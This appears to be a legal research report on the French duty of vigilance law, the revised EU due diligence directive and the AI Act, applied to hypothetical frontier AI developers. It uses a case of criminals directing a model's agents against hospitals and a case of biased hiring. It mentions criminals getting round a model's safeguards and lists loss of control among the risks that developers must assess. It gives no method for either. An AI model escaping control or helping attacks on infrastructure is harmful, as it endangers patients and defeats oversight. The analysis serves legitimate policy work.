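The first award of damages came on 12 March 2026, in a case about the cosmetics company Yves Rocher. In 2012, Yves Rocher bought a majority stake in a Turkish company with a factory in Gebze, near Istanbul. The union Petrol-İş began recruiting there in January 2018, and 157 of the 379 workers joined within a few months. The subsidiary then dismissed 132 employees, many of whom had taken part in the campaign. Turkish labour authorities described the events as anti-union repression.

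Yves Rocher commissioned an audit, changed the local management and signed a settlement in March 2019 that covered 126 of the dismissed workers. A year later, Petrol-İş and two French campaign groups, Sherpa and ActionAid France, sent the company formal notice that its vigilance had been inadequate. They sued in 2022, and 81 former employees eventually joined the case. The claimants also asked for changes to the vigilance plan, but dropped that request after Yves Rocher sold the subsidiary in 2024.

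#### French law for harm in Turkey

Yves Rocher argued that Turkish law applied. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred to claims for injury or loss. But article 16 lets a court apply its own country's overriding mandatory provisions, which are rules so important to that country's public interests that they apply whichever law would otherwise govern the case.

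The Paris court decided that the vigilance law qualified. Parliament had meant it to prevent serious harm abroad as well as in France, and a parliamentary report had described it as mandatory. The case also had a close connection with France, because the duty falls on the French parent company and concerns decisions made at its headquarters. Without this ruling, a French company could have avoided the law in most of the places where its drafters expected it to matter.

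The court also rejected the argument that the claims were too late. According to Gibson Dunn's *France* (2026), the five-year time limit ran from June 2020, when Yves Rocher published its plans, not from the dismissals in 2018. The claimants could not have known about flaws in a plan they had not seen. A company that delays publication therefore gives potential claimants more time to sue.

#### Fault and causation

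The court found Yves Rocher at fault because its 2017 and 2018 plans covered only risks from suppliers and subcontractors, not those from its own subsidiaries. The company replied that it had prioritized businesses it had less control over. The court accepted that companies may rank risks by severity, as the UN Guiding Principles recommend, but held that they must first assess all the activities the law covers. Neither Yves Rocher's code of conduct nor its response after the dismissals made up for the omission.

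Causation was harder to establish because local managers had dismissed the workers. The court reasoned that Yves Rocher could have foreseen the danger, since an audit before the 2012 purchase had found that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions, and international bodies had reported restrictions on union rights in Turkey. The audit and settlement after the dismissals showed that the parent had the power to intervene. The court concluded that if Yves Rocher had identified the risk in its plans, it could have prevented the harm.

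Yves Rocher argued that a better plan would at most have improved the workers' chances of keeping their jobs. Accepting this argument would have reduced the damages, because French courts award only part of the loss when a defendant's fault deprived someone of a chance to avoid it. For example, if a proper plan would have had a 40% chance of preventing a dismissal that cost a worker €8,000, the worker would receive €3,200. The court rejected the argument and treated the poor plan as a cause of the whole loss.

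Bright and colleagues report considerable criticism of this reasoning. The court came close to presuming causation by treating the failure to identify a serious risk as almost enough to prove that the company could have avoided the harm. A plan that mentioned anti-union practices might still not have stopped a determined factory manager. Critics also object that the court treated the company's efforts to put things right as evidence that the company could have acted earlier.

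The criticism about presuming causation is stronger. Yves Rocher's later intervention is reasonable evidence of its power over the factory, since it owned most of the business and could replace the managers. But this power does not prove that a better plan would have led the company to use it in time. The inference was still fairly plausible here, because head office could have told the managers not to dismiss people for joining a union. It would be much less plausible where a company had no such authority over the people who did the harm.

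#### What the workers received

The court held that 72 of the 81 workers had given up their claims by accepting the 2019 settlement. Of the remaining nine, six each received €5,000 for the violation of their freedom of association and €3,000 for economic loss. One of the other three had already won a case in Turkey. The union received €40,000, and the two French groups received a symbolic €1 each.

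The awards totalled €88,002, which Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) describes as "very limited compensation". The cost of defending the case and the damage to its reputation may well have mattered more to Yves Rocher. The judgment took effect immediately, and in late March the company was considering whether to appeal.

The settlement also shows how a company can limit its exposure. The workers accepted it 15 months before Yves Rocher published the plans on which the case against the company later depended, so they could not have known what a French claim might be worth.

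### TotalEnergies and its customers' emissions

TotalEnergies left emissions from its customers' use of its products out of its risk mapping. In 2024 those emissions were equivalent to about 342 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 34 million tonnes from its own operations. Several campaign groups and French local authorities sent the company formal notice in June 2019 and sued it in January 2020.

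The claimants' main request was that TotalEnergies cut its oil production, or the associated emissions, by 37% between 2010 and 2030, and stop new oil and gas projects that had not reached a final investment decision. Disputes over which court should hear the case and who could sue delayed it. In 2023 a judge ruled nearly all the claims inadmissible, but in 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed four groups and the City of Paris to continue.

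TotalEnergies argued that climate change was a global problem outside the vigilance law, and that it had no control over its customers. The Paris Court of Justice (2026) rejected both arguments in its judgment of 25 June 2026. Citing the parliamentary debates and the OECD guidelines, it interpreted "environment" broadly to include the climate. It added that the law makes companies answer only for the risks to which their own activities contribute, not for all human emissions since the Industrial Revolution.

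#### The causation-and-influence test

The court asked whether, in the statute's word, the emissions from burning TotalEnergies' fuel "result" from the group's own activities, rather than adding customers to the list of businesses that a plan must cover. NYU Stern's *TotalEnergies* (2026) describes the court's approach as a two-part test of how strong the causal link is and whether the company can influence its customers' emissions.

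The causal link was very strong because almost everyone who buys oil or gas burns it. The court reasoned that producing a barrel of oil and putting it on the market "inevitably leads to its combustion", wherever and whenever that happens, and that burning it releases an amount of carbon dioxide the company can calculate. TotalEnergies had reported these emissions since 2016 and had acknowledged that it could influence them through its investments and the mix of energy it sold.

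The court relied partly on the Dutch appeal ruling against Milieudefensie in the Shell case, and on *Finch* (2024), in which the UK Supreme Court required a council to consider emissions from burning oil before approving new wells. *Finch* is useful on causation, but it was about a public authority's duty to assess a project. It did not decide how far an oil company is legally responsible for its customers' emissions.

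TotalEnergies announced an appeal on 27 July, according to La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026), and maintains that the law does not cover consumers' use of its products. Its best argument is probably that Parliament named subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers but not customers. The court's broad reading of "result" could bring much of what customers do into the plan despite that omission. But the law has always covered the effects of a company's own activities, and selling fuel is TotalEnergies' main activity.

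#### No targets

The court ordered TotalEnergies to add its customers' emissions to the risk mapping within six months, along with measures to address them. It refused to set a target or prescribe particular measures, because parliament had left those choices to companies. Judges can check whether the measures are reasonable, concrete and consistent with the risk mapping, and whether the company carries them out.

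Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) notes that the order remains in force during the appeal. The court's press release, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026), gives 21 January 2027 as the date of the next hearing. The claimants have a separate claim under the Civil Code, which allows a court to order reasonable measures to prevent ecological damage. The judges postponed that claim until they could see the new plan, so they may yet order more specific measures.

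Torre-Schaub's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes the judgment as combining "substantive expansion with institutional restraint". TotalEnergies now has to explain publicly what it will do about the emissions that make up about 90% of its total. It can still choose a plan that allows its oil and gas production to grow, if the court accepts that the measures are reasonable.

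### Hosted models and released weights

The same test can be applied to the hypothetical developer, which hosts its model, and to a developer that releases its weights for anyone to download.

Both cases differ from an oil company's on causation because most uses of a model are harmless. Case B is closer to the burning of oil. If the model is biased, employers who use it as intended will reject some applicants unfairly, and the developer can estimate how many by testing the model. In case A, a disaster may depend on whether a criminal decides to attack hospitals and has the skill to get round the safeguards.

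A court could read "inevitable" literally and exclude case A from the plan. Or it could consider all the developer's customers together. If one user in a million tried to turn the model's agents against critical infrastructure, a developer with 100 million users should expect about 100 attempts, even though it couldn't predict who would make them. Some attempts would then be practically certain, though a successful attack would not.

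The broader reading seems better suited to a law about risk. A company maps risks to prevent harm, and in the Yves Rocher case the court only asked whether the company could have foreseen the danger. But that case concerned a subsidiary's conduct, which the statute covers explicitly. No French court has yet decided whether a plan must include crimes that customers might commit with a product.

The hypothetical developer can influence its customers' conduct by closing accounts and by correcting a biased model for every employer at once, so it would find it hard to argue that this conduct was beyond its control.

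A developer that has released its model's weights loses most of these powers. People can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and pass copies to others, and the developer cannot recall those copies. It may not know that an employer is using the model to screen applicants. If someone retrained the model to attack hospitals, the developer could also argue that the retraining broke the causal link.

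That would not necessarily take the model outside the law. TotalEnergies cannot supervise its customers' engines either, and the court relied on the company's earlier decisions about what to invest in and sell. A developer makes comparable decisions when it chooses the training data, tests for dangerous abilities and decides whether to release the weights. A court should assess the developer's influence at the time of release, because otherwise a company could escape the duty by giving up control of a dangerous model.

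The two developers would still need different plans. The one that hosts its model could detect and respond to problems after release, but the one that releases weights would have to do much more beforehand, because a mistake would be permanent.

### Whether any frontier developer is covered

The hypothetical developer falls outside the law because its registered office is in the United States. Even if it moved that office to France, the law would cover it only if at least 5,000 of its 6,000 employees worked there, because its total workforce is well below the worldwide threshold.

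Mistral, based in Paris, is the most obvious French candidate. It is a simplified joint-stock company, a legal form the law covers, according to the union confederation CGT. But Mistral had only a few hundred employees in 2025, and a company must reach the employee threshold at the end of two consecutive financial years. Even if Mistral had grown more than tenfold in 2026, the law could not apply to it before the end of 2027.

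A French subsidiary of a US company can itself be covered if it and its own subsidiaries employ at least 5,000 people in France. The Paris offices of OpenAI and Anthropic are much too small, and the French operations of Google, Microsoft and Meta also appear to be well below the threshold. Amazon, which also develops AI models, employs many more than 5,000 people in France, mostly in warehouses and delivery. If one of its French companies meets the threshold, that company needs a vigilance plan, but the plan does not have to cover everything its American parent does.

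The law is more likely to affect frontier developers through their customers. Suppose a French bank with 50,000 employees has a long-term contract for the hypothetical developer's model. The developer is then one of the bank's suppliers, and the bank's plan must cover the developer's activities linked to the contract. If the bank used the model to screen job applicants, it would have good reason to ask for the results of bias tests. The French law would not require the developer to provide them, but the developer might do so to keep the contract.

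### Cases A and B

Suppose the developer moved to Paris and came under the law by employing 5,000 people in France for two years. In case A, a patients' association that believed the plan ignored attacks on hospitals could send formal notice before any harm occurred. The duty to protect people's health and safety would clearly be relevant. If the court followed the broader reading of causation, it could order the developer to map the risk and adopt suitable measures.

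The association could not expect an order to withhold the model or to require human approval for every change to a hospital's systems. It might also wait years for a judgment. The TotalEnergies judgment came seven years after the formal notice, and an AI developer would replace its model many times in that period. The law allows urgent applications, but in 2023 a judge ruled that one about a TotalEnergies oil project in Uganda and Tanzania was inadmissible.

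The plan also has to be public, but a detailed description of how agents could disable a hospital network might help someone do it. The court in the TotalEnergies case expected enough detail for people to understand the main risks and the company's measures. A developer could probably meet that standard by describing the type of attack and its own safeguards, while keeping technical weaknesses confidential.

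After the disaster, families in several countries could sue in Paris under French law, as the Turkish workers did. Their best evidence would be an internal test showing the agents could disable hospital computers, if the developer had then left this risk out of its vigilance plan. They could also point out that the developer closed the attackers' accounts within minutes of discovering the attack, which would suggest that it had the power to intervene.

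The developer would reply that Yves Rocher could give orders to its factory managers, whereas the attackers were strangers trying to avoid detection. The difference is substantial, and the Constitutional Council's requirement of a direct causal link would strengthen the argument. The families would probably need to identify a safeguard that a reasonable plan would have included and show that it would have stopped the attack.

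The developer might also offer settlements soon after the attack. Families with urgent bills could accept a small sum and lose the right to sue before anyone has examined the vigilance plan. The Yves Rocher judgment gives them a reason to ask for the plan and the relevant test results before they sign.

The law covers only serious harm, and in case B the developer would first argue that a difference of two percentage points was not serious. The claimants could answer that discrimination violates a fundamental right and that harm to 20,000 people is wide in scope, which counts towards severity under the UN Guiding Principles that influenced the French law. Their argument would be good, but the French courts have not yet ruled on harm this thinly spread.

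Claims for damages would be difficult because nobody could identify the 20,000 people among the 520,000 from the disfavoured group whom the model rejected. The Paris court also declined to relax the rules of evidence for discrimination in the Yves Rocher case. It refused to compensate the workers for alleged discrimination against women because they had too little objective evidence. If a court did award €8,000 to each of the 20,000 people, the developer would owe €160 million, or about 0.5% of its annual turnover.

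A union or an anti-discrimination group would do better to ask for changes to the vigilance plan. It could argue that the developer must include biased hiring in its risk mapping and monitor whether its measures work, which would be hard to do without measuring rejection rates. The court would probably let the developer decide how small the difference in rejection rates between groups should be, as it let TotalEnergies choose its own targets.

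If the developer ignored such an order, the court could impose a daily penalty. The claimants against TotalEnergies asked for 0.01% of its average annual turnover per day, which would be €3 million a day for the hypothetical developer. The court decided against a penalty, but a company that openly defied an order would have little reason to expect the same decision.

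## The EU due diligence directive after its 2026 revision

Unlike the French law, the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) will cover the hypothetical developer, because it also applies to foreign companies that sell enough in the EU. No company has to comply yet. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass laws implementing the CSDDD and must apply them from 26 July 2029.

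### Which companies are in scope

The amended *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets different tests for EU and non-EU companies. An EU company is in scope if it has more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide net turnover. A non-EU company is in scope if its net turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, regardless of its number of employees. A parent company can also meet either test on its group's combined figures. In each case, the company must meet the test for two consecutive financial years.

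The hypothetical developer earns €4 billion a year in the EU, well above the turnover threshold. A Paris-based rival with the same turnover but only 1,000 employees would be exempt, because the directive covers an EU company only if it exceeds both the turnover and employee thresholds. Mistral would be exempt for the same reason until it had more than 5,000 employees.

*Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of companies in scope at 2,907. Campaigners had estimated about 5,500 for the 2024 version and thought even that too few, according to *The EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)* (Bueno, Bernaz and colleagues, 2024).

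Four large US companies that develop AI models far exceed the turnover threshold. In their annual reports for 2024, Amazon reported sales of about $41 billion in Germany alone, Meta about $38 billion in Europe, and Google's parent, Alphabet, about $100 billion in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Microsoft does not report EU sales separately, but its sales outside the United States were about $137 billion in the year to June 2025. The number of people these companies employ does not affect whether the directive covers them.

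It is harder to tell whether the directive will cover OpenAI and Anthropic, because they do not publish their EU turnover. News organisations put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, and Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. The threshold is roughly $1.75 billion in EU turnover, so on those figures each company would need to earn about 13% of its revenue in the EU to reach it. Both will probably do so if their sales keep growing. Having only a few thousand staff would not exempt them.

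xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, so the whole group's turnover counts, including satellite internet subscriptions and advertising on the social network X. Elon Musk forecast in 2025 that SpaceX would earn about $15.5 billion that year. With xAI's revenue added, the group would be in scope if around a tenth of its sales were in the EU.

The test for foreign companies uses EU turnover in the financial year before last. A US developer's EU turnover in 2026 and 2027 will therefore probably decide whether it has duties from the first day the rules apply, and the relevant period may already have begun.

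Turnover is a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up with 300 employees and hardly any sales could train a model capable of disabling hospital networks, and the directive would not apply to it. A size test makes more sense for supply chains, where large buyers have more influence than small ones.

### What a company has to do

An annex to the directive lists the rights that companies must consider. They include the rights to life and privacy, fair working conditions, freedom of association, and bans on forced labour, child labour and unequal treatment in employment. The annex also covers some environmental damage. Other rights in the treaties it names, such as an adult's right to health, count only if a company can abuse the right, the abuse directly impairs an interest that those treaties protect, and the company could have foreseen the risk.

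The annex covers the main rights at stake in both cases. Its ban on unequal treatment extends to hiring, because it refers to an International Labour Organization convention that also covers access to jobs. Bueno and colleagues find the choice of rights hard to explain and worry that the word "abuse" could set a higher threshold than the UN Guiding Principles do.

The steps resemble those of the OECD guidance but are compulsory:

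1. The company adopts a due diligence policy after consulting its employees, and reviews it at least every two years.
2. It uses reasonably available information to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, then examines those areas in depth.
3. If it cannot deal with everything at once, it ranks the harms by severity and likelihood.
4. It takes appropriate measures to prevent, reduce or end them. These can include changing its business plan or product design, and seeking contractual assurances from business partners.
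5. It provides a remedy for harm that it has caused, alone or jointly with others.
6. It accepts complaints, checks whether its measures work, and publishes an annual statement.

If a complaint is well-founded, the company must treat the harm as one it has identified and take action. Someone who proves to a developer that its model is biased can therefore trigger these duties even if the developer's own risk assessment missed the problem.

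Companies must carry out regular checks only every five years, but they must also check after any significant change and whenever new risks may have arisen. Brunk (2026) therefore expects the five-year interval to matter little (*Civil Law Issues Regarding the Implementation of the EU Supply Chain Directive*, a legal opinion for Oxfam Germany). The release of a much more capable model would almost certainly count as a significant change.

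The duty is an obligation of means. A company does not have to find every harm, and it does not face a penalty for missing one if it complied in full. If it ranked the harms properly, a supervisor cannot punish it merely for leaving a less significant one until later.

### Complaints to supervisors and fines

Unlike France's vigilance law, the directive requires a regulator. Each member state must appoint an independent supervisory authority that can demand information and investigate. A non-EU company answers to the authority in the country where it has a branch. If it has no branch, or has branches in several countries, it answers to the authority in the country where it earns most of its EU turnover.

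Anyone with objective reasons to believe that a company is breaking the rules can submit a concern to any of these authorities, which must pass it to the right one if necessary. The authority has to assess the concern and give reasons for its conclusion. People with a legitimate interest can ask a court or similar body to review the authority's actions or failure to act.

An authority can order a company to stop a breach, provide a remedy and pay a fine. It can also take interim measures against an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm. National law must cap fines at 3% of worldwide net turnover, a level the European Commission associates with the most serious violations. For the hypothetical developer, the cap would be €900 million.

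Bueno and colleagues doubt that authorities could easily enforce penalties against companies based abroad, because the authorities cannot investigate outside the EU. They also ask whether a government would be willing to investigate a very large company that pays tax in its country. A developer with €4 billion in EU sales would have a strong commercial reason to cooperate, but an investigation could still be slow if its staff, computers and test records were in the United States.

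### What the 2026 revision changed

The European Union amended its due diligence directive through *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called Omnibus I. Comparisons by Brunk and by ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, describe most of the main changes.

| Subject | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies in scope | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
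| Non-EU companies in scope | Over €450 million EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion EU turnover |
| Application | In stages from 2027 to 2029 | July 2029 for all companies |
| First search for risks | Map the activities of the company, its subsidiaries and its partners | Identify general areas of risk |
| Last resort with a harmful partner | End the relationship | Suspend the relationship |
| Regular checks | Every 12 months | At least every five years |
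| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |
| Cap on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Civil liability | EU-wide rule | National law |

#### The competitiveness argument

Supporters of the revision argued that the original rules cost European companies too much. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden" in a 2024 report on EU competitiveness. The recitals to Omnibus I add that the very largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers, the greatest impact on people and the most money to spend on due diligence. On this view, limiting the law to those companies would keep much of its benefit and spare thousands of others the expense.

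Small suppliers could also benefit from Omnibus I. A supplier with 200 employees could receive a different questionnaire from each of its large customers, so the revision allows companies to request information from business partners with fewer than 5,000 staff only if they cannot reasonably get it another way.

Other governments have also put pressure on the EU. *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026) points out that the EU's Turnberry trade deal with the United States commits it to ensuring that the directive does not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. New Chinese rules restrict the supply chain information that companies need to comply with the directive.

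The cost argument is reasonable for small suppliers but less persuasive for large companies, partly because the burden Draghi criticised was a forecast. As Brunk notes, the directive did not yet apply at the time. The argument is even weaker for a company as rich as the hypothetical developer.

#### How the Commission consulted

*By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, criticises how the Commission prepared the revision. The Commission held a closed roundtable on 6 February 2025 instead of a public consultation. At least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on the participant list represented business interests, and only 13 described themselves as non-governmental organisations. Transparency International EU obtained the list 17 months later through a formal request for documents.

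The small businesses that the revision was supposed to help also had little access to policymakers. They and their representatives accounted for fewer than 4% of the published meetings with the responsible commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, with his staff and with the member who led the European Parliament's work on the revision. ExxonMobil met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable and later said that the directive had been "modified because of our advocacy".

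In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in the Commission's process. The Commission maintains that it speaks with workers, businesses and citizens. ExxonMobil had reasons to exaggerate its influence, and an unbalanced consultation does not prove the cost argument wrong. But the imbalance left the Commission with much less evidence from the people the directive protects, who would have been most likely to challenge that argument.

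### Compensation under national law

The 2024 version would have given victims in every member state a right to compensation if a company intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end harm and that failure caused them damage. A company would not have been liable for damage that only its business partners had caused. Bueno and colleagues describe these conditions as quite restrictive, particularly because claimants would have had to prove all of them.

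Omnibus I deleted the EU-wide liability rule, on the ground that member states should decide such matters. It also deleted the provision on unions and campaign groups suing on victims' behalf. States may still make their liability rules override foreign law, but they no longer have to. In the Yves Rocher case, the Turkish workers could rely on the French vigilance law only because the Paris court decided that it overrode foreign law.

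The revised directive keeps some protections for people who can sue under national law over a company's failure to carry out due diligence. If they win, they are entitled to full compensation but not punitive damages. National law must give them at least five years to bring a claim. Once they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a developer's internal safety tests.

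Lawyers disagree about whether the directive still requires states to allow compensation claims. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre, the prevailing view is that it does not. Others object that the remaining rules on compensation would then have no effect in a state that provided no liability.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights identifies action by supervisors and remediation by companies as two other routes to a remedy. A company's duty to remedy harm it caused does not depend on fault, so it could be more useful to victims than a negligence claim. But Brunk thinks victims probably cannot enforce this duty in court themselves and would have to rely on the supervisor to order the remedy.

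Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that states should introduce civil liability, whether or not EU law requires it, to gain the advantages of private enforcement. Rühl also says they should ensure that victims can effectively pursue claims in European courts.

The weekly woxx's *« Il faut assurer l'effectivité de la directive »* (2026) reports a law firm's conclusion that Luxembourg's current legislation is insufficient to guarantee civil liability. Germany's existing supply chain law expressly provides that a breach does not in itself create civil liability, so victims there have to use general injury law. Brunk explains that under that law, a company's public statements about human rights do not by themselves give it a duty of care. In England, by contrast, courts can treat similar statements as evidence of such a duty under the *Vedanta* ruling.

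There is a good case for Rühl's proposal. Victims have a direct reason to pursue a company that a supervisor might be too busy or reluctant to investigate, and a fine does not compensate them. The main drawback is that separate national rules could treat victims of the same harm very differently.

### Data labellers, chips and minerals

The directive clearly covers the work and materials that go into a model. A company's chain of activities includes what its direct and indirect suppliers contribute to its products and services. For a frontier developer, this means the contractors who label training data, the factories that make its chips and the mines that produce the metals in them.

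In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter for harmful text. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour from the contractor, Sama, and some described lasting psychological effects. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its other costs. The directive's annex includes a living wage and safe and healthy working conditions. A developer in scope would need to find out what labellers received, since paying the contractor more might not raise their wages.

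Harm further up the chain is harder for a developer to influence. In 2018 Samsung, a major maker of memory chips, apologised to people who had developed cancer and other serious illnesses after working in its chip and display factories, and agreed to compensate them. UN experts reported in 2024 that the armed group M23 controlled mines at Rubaya, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and was collecting at least $800,000 a month from the mineral trade there. The mines are a major source of tantalum, a metal found in many electronic components. A developer may be unable to trace the tantalum in its servers to a particular mine.

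The directive allows for these differences by making the appropriate measures depend partly on a company's influence over the partner concerned. A developer can rewrite its next labelling contract, but it might have to work with other chip buyers to have any effect on a mine. If nothing else works, the developer should suspend the relationship where its contract and the governing law allow. It does not have to if suspension would clearly cause more severe harm to people or the environment than the original problem.

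That could be awkward for a developer with only one possible supplier of the chips it needs. The recitals to Omnibus I address such dependence and still provide for suspension as a last resort. But the developer can continue the relationship without risking a penalty as long as it has an improved plan that it reasonably expects to succeed. A determined developer could probably rely on such a plan for a long time.

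Data centres can also harm people. In 2025 campaigners accused xAI of polluting neighbourhoods in Memphis, Tennessee, with the gas turbines that powered its data centre. The directive's annex covers emissions that damage a person's health. A data centre that a developer runs itself is part of its own operations, while one it rents from a cloud company belongs to a supplier.

### What customers do with a model

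The chain of activities is much narrower on the customer's side, where it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product by business partners acting for the company or on its behalf. An employer that uses a model to screen applicants does none of these things for the developer, and neither does a criminal who directs the model's agents against a hospital.

Van den Berghe and colleagues warn that this leaves important gaps in covering harm from the use, sale and disposal of products. It also departs from the UN and OECD standards, which cover the whole value chain. Bueno and colleagues give the example of banks, which do not have to carry out due diligence on the businesses they lend to.

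Even resale may fall outside the rule on distribution. A cloud platform that sells access to a developer's model is arguably distributing it, but the rule mentions only products, while the rule on suppliers mentions both products and services. A model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service than a product.

The Paris court brought customers' emissions into TotalEnergies' vigilance plan by treating them as a result of the company's own activities. It is unclear whether that reasoning will survive the CSDDD, because France can adjust its law to match the directive, and member states cannot impose general duties that differ from the directive's main steps, including the identification of risks.

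Member states can still adopt stricter due diligence rules for specific products, services or situations. The recitals to Omnibus I cite emerging risks as a reason for this exception. A member state could probably require due diligence for AI agents that operate hospital systems, in addition to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. But the recitals do not allow states to use the exception to regulate due diligence in an entire sector, so a law covering the whole AI industry would be much harder to defend.

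### Hosted models as "own operations"

A developer might still be responsible for harm on the customer's side if running its model counts as one of its "own operations", which the directive covers without any of these limits. The directive does not define that term, and no court has decided whether it includes running a model.

There are good arguments that a hosted model qualifies. It produces every answer on computers that the developer controls, whereas petrol burns in someone else's engine. The directive's definition of the chain of activities refers to suppliers' work on "the provision of services by that company", which implies that the company itself provides the service. A company must also consider risk factors that include its products and services, and one of the preventive measures is to change their design. Brunk thinks that courts may interpret the directive using the UN Guiding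 Principles, which cover harm linked to a company's products and services.

The developer would reply that this interpretation makes the limits on downstream duties almost meaningless for companies that sell services. A bank runs its lending systems on its own computers, yet EU legislators chose not to make it check its borrowers. The directive also refers to people affected by a company's "products, services and operations", which suggests that services and operations differ. The recitals to Omnibus I place product safety law outside the directive, so a developer could argue that defects in a model fall under that law instead.

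The best interpretation probably separates what the model does from what a customer does with the result. When an agent sends harmful commands to a hospital network, it sends them from the developer's servers. A loan is different because the borrower decides what to do with the money. If a model treats one group worse when ranking job applicants, it does so before the employer sees the list, although the employer makes the final decision. If a customer asks for general advice and later uses it to hurt someone, the harm is much more clearly the customer's act.

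On this interpretation, a developer that released its model's weights would have fewer duties after release, because other people would run the copies. Its own operations would still include training, testing and the decision to release, so it could not ignore a bias it had built into the model. But other developers might be tempted to let a cloud company or their customers run their models, so that they could argue that the harm had happened outside their own operations.

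The Commission could clarify the matter in its general guidelines, which are due by 26 July 2027. Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026) describes the group's July submission to the Commission. The directive also calls for sector-specific guidance but sets no deadline for it. Guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU would make the final decision.

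### Cases A and B

Suppose the national laws are in force and a supervisor accepts that running a hosted model is one of the developer's own operations. In case A, a patients' association could warn the supervisor before anything happened. The association would not have to wait three months after a formal notice, as in France, or pay for a lawsuit. The supervisor could demand the developer's test results and, if an attack seemed imminent, order emergency measures such as suspending the agents' access to hospital systems.

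The supervisor would need experts who could understand those results, and the developer could argue that it had properly ranked the risk as severe but unlikely. Because priority depends on likelihood as well as severity, a low estimate of likelihood could justify dealing with other risks first. The supervisor would find it hard to prove the ranking wrong without a better estimate.

After the disaster, the largest possible fine would be €900 million, less than 0.2% of the €500 billion in losses, and it would go to the state, not the victims. A supervisor could separately order the developer to provide a remedy, which the 3% cap on fines would not limit. But remediation is voluntary when a company's business partners alone caused the harm, and the developer would probably claim this if the attackers had held ordinary customer accounts. The families could answer that the developer jointly caused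 the harm by running the agents without adequate safeguards.

Families who sued for damages would depend on national law, normally that of the country where the hospital was, so families in Germany and India could have different rights against the same developer. Those who could sue in an EU court over a breach of due diligence could use the directive's disclosure rules to ask to see the developer's internal tests.

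In case B, a rejected applicant could tell the supervisor little beyond the rejection itself. But an anti-discrimination group could buy access to the model and test it with fictitious applications. If it found a consistent gap between the two ethnic groups, that should be enough for the supervisor to open an investigation. The supervisor could then demand the developer's own records.

The group could also complain to the developer on behalf of affected applicants. If the complaint were well founded, the developer would have to act on the bias, but the directive does not specify how small the remaining difference must be. The two sides would argue about the severity of the harm, much as they would under the French law.

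The directive could also reach the same bias through employers. Hiring is clearly part of an employer's own operations, so any employer in scope would have to consider whether its screening software treated applicants fairly. The hypothetical developer, with 6,000 employees, is too large to use the protection against information requests that Omnibus I gives to smaller business partners. It might claim that its test results were trade secrets, but trade secrecy does not protect essential information that an employer needs to identify harm.

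## AI laws that require frontier developers to assess and manage risk

The EU's due diligence directive will not apply to any company until July 2029, but the EU and several US states already have laws that require frontier developers to look for dangers in their models and act on them. These laws require much of the same work as a French vigilance plan, though they rarely use the term "due diligence".

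The legal scholar Viljanen calls the result a "horizontal meta-effect". Direct and indirect horizontal effect both depend on someone going to court, whereas under the meta-effect a statute requires the company to build procedures in which its staff must consider rights before anyone is harmed. A court can correct one company's conduct in one case, usually years later, but a good review before a model's release could protect everyone the model affects. However, a company can follow a procedure perfectly and still release a harmful model.

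### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this group if training it took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations, and the European Commission can add other models. The developer's turnover and staff numbers don't matter. The duties apply to the hypothetical developer, and they would apply even to a start-up too small for the CSDDD to cover if it trained such a model and offered it in the EU.

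The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" more broadly than this report uses systemic harm in case B. The definition reproduced with the Act's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Case A therefore involves a systemic risk under the Act, even though the harm is catastrophic.

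Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from intruders. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

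Independent experts wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) is far more detailed than anything in the French vigilance law. Signatories must examine four risks for every model the code covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each could cause harm.

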